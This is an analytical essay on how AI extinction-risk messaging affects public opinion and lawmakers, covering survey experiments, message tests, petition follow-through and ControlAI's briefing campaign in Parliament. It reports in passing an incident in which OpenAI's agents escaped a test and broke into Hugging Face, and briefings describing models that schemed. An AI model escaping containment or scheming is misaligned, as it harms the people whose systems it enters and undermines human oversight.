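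*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such a distraction occurs in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, run on the recruitment site Prolific between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to see five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to see none. All the headlines and texts were based on real news, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

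Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. An adjusted P-value below 0.05 is the usual threshold for treating an effect as more than chance. The P-values are adjusted because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and without adjustment, chance alone would produce three or four false positives at that threshold.

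| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: AI's capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: AI's capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: AI's capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: AI's capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: AI's capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
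| Immediate risks: AI's capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to about one person in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. That is modest, but it came from only five headlines.

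Six of the seven rows on immediate risks are positive, the opposite of what we would expect if extinction crowded out other worries. In Study 1, the extinction headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The exception is Study 2, where people seemed to think present harms would matter less after reading about extinction, though the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the threshold. Study 3, which was larger and partly meant to check such results, found no drop. Its P-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the result is consistent with a small drop but not with one of 0.42. There is therefore good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people think present harms are less likely, but weaker evidence that it doesn't make them think those harms matter less.

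Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of immediate risks, which suggests that many did not take extinction literally. Perhaps they could not picture it, or perhaps they had rated the immediate risks so near the top of the scale that little room was left.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". People can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but a parliament has a fixed number of sitting days and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, treats the experiments as evidence only that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals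 from present harms. It leaves open whether such talk affects funding, regulators' attention or which experts get a hearing, and cites other scholars who argue that official agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Government actions in late 2023 are mixed evidence of how warnings about extinction affect policy. At Britain's AI safety summit that November, three of the four sessions on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. An American executive order issued the same week covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the gravest dangers. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the warnings about extinction, and researchers can't run an experiment that randomly assigns governments to see different headlines.

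### Human-like language and the "Doomsday" packet

Some critics of AI coverage object more to its wording than to its subject. A reporter who writes that a model "thinks" or "decides" may lead readers to imagine a mind and so overestimate what the system can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026.

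Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading a seven- or eight-page packet of excerpts from published articles. The researchers prepared two versions of the excerpts. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Half the packets were about language models and half were about the systems that recommend products and videos. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right.

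The wording made almost no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, such as who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will outperform doctors. For 12 of them, the results favoured no difference between the two versions, and for the last they were inconclusive. The experiment covered a single sitting, so years of reading about machines that "think" could still have an effect.

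To check that reading could change minds in so short a time, the researchers instead gave 97 of the 815 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks. One passage suggests that AI may soon rival nuclear weapons in power. They report the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change than no change.

- For AI's overall effect on society, the factor was about 147,000. Readers came away clearly more negative.
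- For whether safety testing works, it was 37. Readers had less faith in testing.
- For whether AI will replace human workers, the results favoured no change by a factor of 7.
- For whether people could lose control of AI, they were inconclusive.

The last result is surprising, since loss of control is central to the case for existential risk. Readers may have become more pessimistic about AI in general without adopting the specific belief that would justify their pessimism. A study of 97 readers may also be too small to detect a slight shift in that belief.

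Even the finding about safety testing is less secure than it looks. For both testing and loss of control, the second survey used different questions from the first, and everyone answered the two sets in the same order. If the second set drew more pessimistic answers, readers would seem to have changed their minds when they had not. This would not bias the comparison between the two wordings, because both groups answered the same questions, but it could bias the result for the Doomsday readers, whom the researchers compared only with their own earlier answers.

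Those readers also used more human-like language when they described a chatbot afterwards. Hou and her colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere they call a factor of 2.9 weak.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Both of those experiments tested whether a warning changes what people believe, but campaigners usually want to know which of several warnings to use. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the *From Catastrophic to Concrete* authors work, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The foundation wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

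Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw 15 screens, each with four of the 18 messages chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. That makes 60 messages per person, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times (60 ÷ 18), and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times. In its simplest form, the score is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

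A message that people saw 3,500 times, chose as best 1,100 times and chose as worst 700 times would score about 0.11. One that people always chose as best would score 1, and one they always chose as worst would score −1.

Many people rate everything highly when asked to rate each message, and this method avoids that by forcing them to choose. But people pick one best and one worst message on every screen, so if all 18 messages appear equally often, their scores must add up to zero. Some will score above zero and some below, whether all of them are persuasive or none is. A low score means that people preferred the other messages, but it doesn't show that the message put them off. Nor does a higher score show that a message would change anything people do.

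Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by the three about children, which scored similarly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. The average for mental health was low mostly because of one message, in which a person described an AI therapist that had made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero. A differently written message about extinction might also have changed that theme's average, but the theme did poorly in nearly every group, which suggests that wording was not the only problem.

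A trial in Britain got a similar result by another method. Social Change Lab studies social movements in AI safety, climate and animal rights, according to its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In March 2026 it ran a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post about the trial, reports that human extinction mobilised people least, with a score of 14 out of 100. Getting similar results in two countries with two methods makes it less likely that Seismic's result was an accident of wording.

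### Why extinction might score low

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the result. Reminders of death make people anxious, and research on "terror management" finds that people respond by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the reminder. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI speeds up its own improvement feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more readily with information they can relate to themselves (the self-reference effect), but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

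The paper acknowledges that these ideas come from other fields and that it has no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. The team's own test and other experiments allow a rough check.

Fear of death doesn't explain the ranking well. The headlines in the Zurich experiments made existential risks seem more credible, so people don't simply dismiss warnings of extinction. Messages about children also did very well, even though people in Seismic's focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. But Seismic asked about acting, and fear might still stop people who believe a warning from acting on it.

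The self-reference effect fits better, since most people have a job or know a child. But respondents aged 65 and over were among the most receptive to messages about jobs, and most Americans that age have retired. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren, but that is a looser sense of relating a message to oneself. Inequality and mental health are also part of everyday life, yet messages about them scored below those about weapons of mass destruction, which hardly any Americans have seen used.

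No experiment here tested the point about exponential growth. A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction from AI is unlikely, so they see little reason to sign a petition against it. Seismic itself cites polls showing that the public considers catastrophe unlikely. If disbelief is the main obstacle, people should become more receptive once something makes the danger more believable.

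### Incidents, messengers and parties

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests by the research firm Engagious, one at the end of July 2026 and one in August. Groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial up or down as they listened to scripts. The first script argued that catastrophic risks deserve concern because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

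For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

The story of the break-in may be why the second script did better, but Engagious didn't assign people to scripts at random. The second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics, and it differed in other ways. News in the intervening weeks could also have affected the results. A trial that randomly gave some people the executives' warnings and others the break-in story would be cheap, and would show whether a real incident persuades conservatives better than a famous name.

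Researchers can also separate a message from its messenger by removing the name. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, showed American voters anonymous quotations from Altman and other prominent people in random order. This method reveals which words appeal to people, but it can't predict how they will react to the same words on the news, where they know that the speaker sells AI.

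Information without a famous name attached can also change opinions. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human manager or an "AI boss". In a survey weeks later, working for an AI had hardly affected their views on using AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology shifted them significantly. This is some evidence for the deficit model, although whether officials should use AI is a more familiar question than whether it might escape human control.

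The best message may differ between countries. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026), produced for the consultancy Teneo, used a randomised trial to test which arguments about AI shift attitudes. The trial was part of research that included 2,004 British adults and 102 members of Parliament. Teneo reports that safety has replaced jobs as the main British worry about AI. That seems to conflict with Seismic's American ranking, but "safety" can cover anything from scams to superintelligence, and the subject that worries people most is not always the one that makes them act.

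Frames that blame someone may appeal across party lines. *UK Compass*, a report on British voters, tested several ways to present AI regulation and found that only one, reining in the power of technology billionaires, united supporters of the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist party Reform. A majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. This is another stated preference, and people could adopt the frame without learning why AI systems might be dangerous.

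In the United States, Republicans and Democrats differ less over what the rules should be than their rhetoric suggests. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats were, but more Republicans wanted it than opposed it. Engagious found that conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures more readily. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America restrained itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

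### What people do afterwards

Seismic and Social Change Lab both relied on what people said would make them act. The largest experiment to track people's responses to a real petition suggests that such answers are unreliable. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, or none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for the technology, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

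The statements changed opinions in the expected directions. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view.

Then the researchers offered people three Change.org petitions, one to match each statement. Nearly 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

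The ranking of the petitions also changed when people actually signed. In the survey, 17% of people who had read no statement chose the pessimistic petition and 16% chose the balanced one. Among actual signers from all the groups, 52% signed the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. The comparison is rough because the two sets of people are not identical, but it shows the danger of picking a message by asking people what would move them. The theme that scores highest in a MaxDiff test may not get the most signatures.

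Changing people's opinions did not get more of them to act. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share willing to sign petitions by about 3 points, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation overall. The pessimistic statement, which was about jobs, changed opinions more than the other two but did not produce a matching increase in support for petitions. That should concern campaigners who plan to rely on messages about jobs. The experiment did not test a message about extinction, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

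*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), however, reports that conversations with an AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. It also warns that, in other fields, a message's effect on attitudes does not always match its effect on actions. Researchers therefore need to measure both.

The case against extinction messages also relies on average scores, but a campaign may need only a small number of very committed people. Suppose that 5% of people choose an extinction message as best every time they see it, while everyone else chooses it as best 15% of the time and as worst 35% of the time. Its score would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (0.15 − 0.35), or −0.14, which looks like failure, but 5% of American adults is about 13 million people. A message that everyone mildly likes could score far higher without recruiting anyone.

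Seismic comes close to conceding this in a footnote, which says that early warnings of mortal danger moved its authors and others in the AI safety community to act, though it thinks such people are unusual. Street protests by this committed minority have been small so far. The biggest yet held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, according to the LessWrong post. Seismic could check for a larger hidden minority by publishing how many respondents consistently chose the extinction messages.

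The tests may also be out of date. Both came before the summer of 2026, and by that August the Existential Risk Observatory had recorded a further rise in Americans' unprompted awareness of extinction risk from AI. A message that seemed far-fetched in October 2025 might do better after news of AI agents breaking into a company. There seems to be no published repeat of the Seismic test since then.

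### Whether a jobs campaign would reduce extinction risk

Even if messages about jobs and children bring in more supporters, the resulting laws may have nothing to do with loss of control. Battiston and colleagues offered people a list of policies that included a tax on robots, a universal income, higher unemployment benefits, education and tax credits. These are sensible to debate if the worry is unemployment, but none would stop a company from building a system it could not control. The list also included stricter regulation of large technology companies, and whether that would help depends on what the regulations require.

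Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at "shallow interventions" such as age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with larger dangers. Companies might also dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

They answer that some laws serve both purposes. Public anger over a teenager's suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda, though they offer the comparison as a guide, not a prediction.

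How well this works depends on the details of the law. A rule written after a suicide might require developers to check how a chatbot talks to distressed teenagers. Inspectors would gain experience and access to the companies, but they would not check whether a system resists being switched off. Someone would have to add that test, and would probably have to explain to legislators why it is needed. A campaign that never mentioned loss of control would have done little to prepare them, although some legislators have signed a statement that explicitly mentions extinction.

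The dial tests offer some support for a middle course. In the first round, participants backed six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Three bear directly on loss of control: government testing of AI systems for risks, compulsory incident reporting, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The others concern chip exports, state laws and local decisions about data centres. Engagious recommends starting with jobs, children and privacy, then discussing the Hugging Face break-in, then future catastrophe, and ending with the specific measures. No randomised trial ending with a real petition has yet compared that sequence with a message about jobs alone or extinction alone.

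## How legislators and officials are informed

Legislators vote on farming, pensions, prisons and defence, and rarely have time to study one subject closely, so they learn most of what they know about AI from other people. Companies, campaigners and academics meet them in person, brief their staff, testify at hearings or pay for a specialist to work in their offices. Constituents write to them, and panels of scientists publish assessments that parliamentary researchers summarise in a few pages.

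### The value of forty-five minutes

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80–85% of the British politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for tasks such as drafting a speech. She briefs politicians for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to ban superintelligence.

An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Because nobody in such an office can spend a week reading about AI, many politicians found a 45-minute briefing valuable. They also liked being able to ask "silly questions".

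Members of Congress have larger staffs, but staff time is just as scarce. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If he was right, one 45-minute meeting is more time than a staffer would otherwise spend on the subject in a year. The visitor also has a lot of influence over the staffer's first impression, since months may pass before anyone argues the other side.

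### Staff and fellows

In Congress, outsiders mostly meet staff. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 of these meetings, which Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety. The chief of staff is usually the most influential person in an office, followed by the legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and then interns and fellows. Orpheus mostly met assistants and correspondents, who would have had to persuade the people above them before anything happened.

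The staffers were more open-minded than Orpheus had expected. Many seemed worried about extinction, but they were glad someone else was working on it and had no plans to do so themselves. About one office in ten was considering introducing or helping to write legislation. Orpheus counted roughly four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help. Staffers wanted a draft bill and Orpheus had not brought one, which may partly explain why most offices did not act on their concern.

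Orpheus also mentioned loss of control only as one danger in a longer list, and later regretted not emphasising it more. Some staffers may have left the meeting worried about AI without hearing the main argument.

Fellowships place specialists in a legislator's office or an agency for about a year. An outside organisation recruits the fellows and usually pays their salaries. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress this way since 1973, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service now does the same with specialists in AI and other new technologies. Unlike a visiting expert, a fellow is on hand when a draft bill arrives at short notice. Fellows rank low, but Orpheus points out that they may have a lot of influence if an office trusts them as its experts on a subject.

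The arrangement may also let its funders shape policy. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on extinction risk, was financing Horizon's fellows in congressional offices. Horizon says it takes no positions on policy. There seems to be no published study comparing what offices with and without a fellow know about AI, or how they vote on it.

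### Hearings

At a congressional hearing, witnesses submit written testimony, make a short statement and answer questions from members, who usually get five minutes each. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses. The political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You compiled records of about 74,000 hearings held between 1960 and 2018, and found that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. The information members get from a hearing therefore depends partly on the chair's preferences.

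Legislators can also misunderstand a witness. When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, its chair, Richard Blumenthal, reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Even so, four months later Blumenthal and a Republican colleague proposed licensing the developers of advanced AI.

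Campaigners can help bring about hearings. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group with a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, where it had one member of staff. The witnesses included ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, and people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. That is impressive access for one employee, but we can't tell from it what the Canadian members learned.

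### Scientific assessments

After the AI safety summit of November 2023, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report. About a hundred experts review the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how developers might prevent it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can all support it.

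Few legislators will read such a long document, so it mostly reaches them through intermediaries. The House of Lords Library, which prepares background papers for peers, quotes the document's finding that some systems "have begun to display rudimentary versions" of abilities that could undermine human oversight. The Library adds that, according to experts, today's systems cannot undermine human control. Some news reports of Evan Hubinger's warning left out a similar caveat.

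The Library also draws on the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises the British government's own tests of more than 30 AI systems. Politicians can quote such material more safely than they can quote a campaigner. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the International AI Safety Report in a speech in Munich in 2025, and García Martínez quotes both the report and the speech in her briefings. The report makes no recommendations, but the Labour peer Philip Hunt cites its 2026 edition in support of an international pause (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*).

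### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI began its British campaign in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its nine to fifteen employees worked on briefing British politicians. A 2026 assessment co-written by the forum user lgonza divides the campaign into five steps.

1. **Cold contact.** Staff email politicians they have never met and keep writing if they get no answer. García Martínez first looked for people with an interest in AI, but found that slow. She reports that nobody was angry about her reminders and that some people thanked her for them.
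2. **Briefing.** Two staff usually attend. García Martínez opens with the names on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, because politicians recognise some of them. She then explains that developers train AI systems rather than programming them line by line, describes experiments in which models schemed, and points out that builders of bridges and makers of medicines must show that their products are safe.
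3. **Request to sign.** Staff ask the politician to support a short statement.
4. **Public statement.** Some signatories go on to give speeches or write articles.
5. **Parliamentary action.** Signatories ask ministers questions, secure debates and propose changes to the law.

Early on, several MPs and staffers warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word, and by 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The word had scored worst in message tests with the public, but a legislator who has 45 minutes to ask questions may react differently from someone who reads a sentence on a screen.

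The statement's wording also made it easier to sign. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which an MP can accept without agreeing with them. The rest praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. That promise was in Labour's manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign just to support the manifesto.

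The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, once on an international moratorium. On 18 March a cross-party group of MPs proposed amendment NC12 to a cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later proposed similar powers, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

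Sobel then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the authorities. Defining superintelligence by what a system can do avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence, but an inspector would have to judge whether a system had that ability before the system used it.

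More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It has also rejected a kill switch. ControlAI has reached its fifth step without changing the law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November 2026 as the date for the bill's second reading, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

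### What the figures leave out

ControlAI reports that about 48.5% of the politicians it briefed went on to sign, counting only those who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began. The rate excludes politicians who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the briefing started, and everyone who never agreed to meet. The last group is by far the largest and probably the least interested, so ControlAI could not expect half of Parliament to sign if it briefed everyone.

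The 48.5% rate also implies that many signatures did not come from briefings. Even if all 160 meetings had been with new people, they would have produced only 78 of the 125 signatures. Some of the other 47 signatories may have needed no persuading. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who presumably already knew about the subject.

lgonza's assessment compares the campaign with eight others and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff founded, and they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on a draft. They disclose all this and also recommend giving ControlAI more money.

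The figure of 94 signatories a year includes MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures, whereas some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. The comparison changes if only MPs are counted.

| Campaign | What it asked MPs to support | MPs | Years | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, 2005 | A motion calling for a binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 | 118 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 1 | 87 |
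| ControlAI, 2024 | Its statement on AI | about 47 | 1.3 | 35 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 | 35 |

ControlAI had a harder task in some respects. Few MPs had heard of its subject, while the People's Pledge had experienced insiders and a public that already wanted a referendum. Many MPs will also sign a parliamentary motion more readily than a statement about extinction. The claim that ControlAI was unusually efficient is weaker, because it gained about 31 signatories a year for each person briefing politicians, while Zero Hour gained 22 if it had two such staff, or 45 if it had one.

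### Did support spread on its own?

García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that support grew steadily from about 10 signatories to 40 or 50 and then began to spread through Parliament. Signatories introduced colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had joined. This would be an example of the two-step flow inside a legislature.

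The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a simple model of such growth in 1969, to forecast sales of new products:

new adopters = (*p* + *q* × share already adopted) × those remaining

Here *p* is the chance that a person adopts in a given month without influence from earlier adopters, for instance after a briefing from ControlAI, and *q* measures how strongly earlier adopters influence others to adopt. If *q* is zero, monthly sign-ups decline slowly as fewer people remain. If *q* is much larger than *p*, sign-ups accelerate until the pool of remaining people starts to run out, and the total follows an S-shaped curve.

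In May 2025 García Martínez reported that a third of the roughly 70 politicians she had met, or about 24, had signed. ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter on 11 November, less than a week after announcing that it had 85. The count had passed 100 by 9 December, when Hersey (2025) reported it in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*.

| Period | Signatories | New signatories a month |
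|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to mid-May 2025 | 0 to about 24 | 4 |
| Mid-May to early November 2025 | about 24 to 85 | 11 |
| Early November to 9 December 2025 | 85 to just over 100 | 14 |
| 9 December 2025 to 5 May 2026 | just over 100 to 125 | 5 |

Sign-ups sped up during 2025, as García Martínez says, but after December they slowed to less than half the earlier rate. Early in 2026 she wrote that the message was "spreading faster and faster", which may have been true of speeches and debates but not of signatures. On 30 July the total was still "more than 125" (Ahmed, 2026, in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*), although a journalist may have used an old figure.

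About 1,700 people sit in the UK's legislatures. If all of them are potential signatories, the first two rows of the table give *p* ≈ 0.0016 and *q* ≈ 0.17 a month. After the first 100 people signed, the model predicts (0.0016 + 0.17 × 100/1,700) × 1,600, or about 19 new signatories in the next month, and more in each month after that. The total would have reached about 240 by 5 May 2026, nearly twice the actual number.

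If instead only 150 politicians would ever have signed, the same two rows give a higher *p* and *q*, and the model predicts about 135 signatories by May, which is much closer to the actual count. That would mean colleagues did influence one another, but within a small group of sympathetic people, nearly all of whom had already signed. Another possible explanation is that staff turned from collecting signatures to debates and amendments. Almost any S-shaped curve will also fit so few counts.

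Faster growth doesn't prove imitation either, because *q* also captures the effect of anything that increases along with the number of signatories, such as a better pitch, more news about AI or more emails from constituents. The study of doctors and the new antibiotic had this problem. When Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed its data in 2001, the apparent influence of colleagues vanished once they controlled for the drug companies' advertising.

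The drop in the number of briefings per signature is better evidence for García Martínez's claim. Her first 70 or so briefings coincided with about 24 signatures. By February 2026 she had given 140, and ControlAI had more than 110 supporters at about that time, so the second 70 coincided with at least 86 more signatures. Some of those people had probably met her earlier and taken months to decide, and others may have signed after seeing the news. ControlAI could settle much of this by publishing the date of each signature, whether a briefing came first, and who made the introduction.

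### Letters from constituents

ControlAI also lets people send a ready-made message to their representatives. Andrea reports that over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have sent more than 160,000 messages, about five each. According to lgonza, British subscribers sent more than 10,000 of these emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with about two briefings per signature.

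Experiments on other issues suggest that contact from constituents can have a larger effect. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan had campaign groups email a randomly chosen set of state legislators about a smoking ban, and those legislators voted for it more often than the rest. Bergan and Richard Cole later tested phone calls about an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. Legislators whose constituents called were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Both experiments assigned legislators at random, which makes their results hard to dismiss. But state legislators may hear little from voters about such bills, so a few calls stand out more than one of a thousand identical emails to an MP.

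The Congressional Management Foundation's surveys of staff in Washington have repeatedly found that staff give more weight to messages people write themselves than to form letters. This is a problem for tools that appeal to people mainly because they take only a few seconds to use.

The emails may still help indirectly. García Martínez thinks they made MPs take the issue more seriously and so made briefings easier to arrange. To test this, ControlAI could prompt subscribers to email their MPs only in randomly chosen constituencies, then check whether those MPs accept meetings more often than others.

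### Washington

The Center for AI Policy made a more ambitious attempt to brief Congress directly. By its own count, it held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and ran eight briefings on Capitol Hill that reached over 150 staffers. It wrote a model law that would require a licence to develop the most advanced AI, and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. It closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. Hiring mistakes contributed, and its former staff also blame donors' preference for funding research. They do not claim to know how much difference the meetings made.

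ControlAI's results look better partly because they are easier to count. An MP can sign a statement at the end of a meeting, but a congressional staffer cannot sign for the member. García Martínez held 126 of her 140 introductory briefings with politicians themselves. In about nine months in the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices.

Some congressional offices knew very little about AI. In an account that García Martínez quotes, Green-Lowe says that at least five offices were surprised in December 2024 to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025 he met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works. Two months later, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. These are an advocate's anecdotes, in an article arguing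 for more advocacy, so they show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

A legislator can also strongly influence AI policy without learning anything about loss of control. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican known for her work on children's safety online. She feared that the ban would block state laws protecting children. Cruz offered to shorten it to five years and exempt such laws if they did not place an undue burden on AI systems, and Blackburn was ready to accept.

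More than a hundred children's safety groups urged Blackburn not to support the compromise. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reportedly reviewed it quickly and concluded that it would not protect the laws she cared about. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as an independent legal research organisation, and it had a core team of 28 at the end of 2025. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

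The vote overstates how united the Senate had been, because senators had little reason to defend the ban once the deal collapsed. State governors and attorneys general had also objected, so it is impossible to say how much the legal analysis mattered. But Blackburn had to decide within days, and the analysis dealt with that decision. A general briefing on superintelligence would not have told her what the exemption did. She also trusted the children's groups because they had worked on her issue for years.

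### What a signature shows

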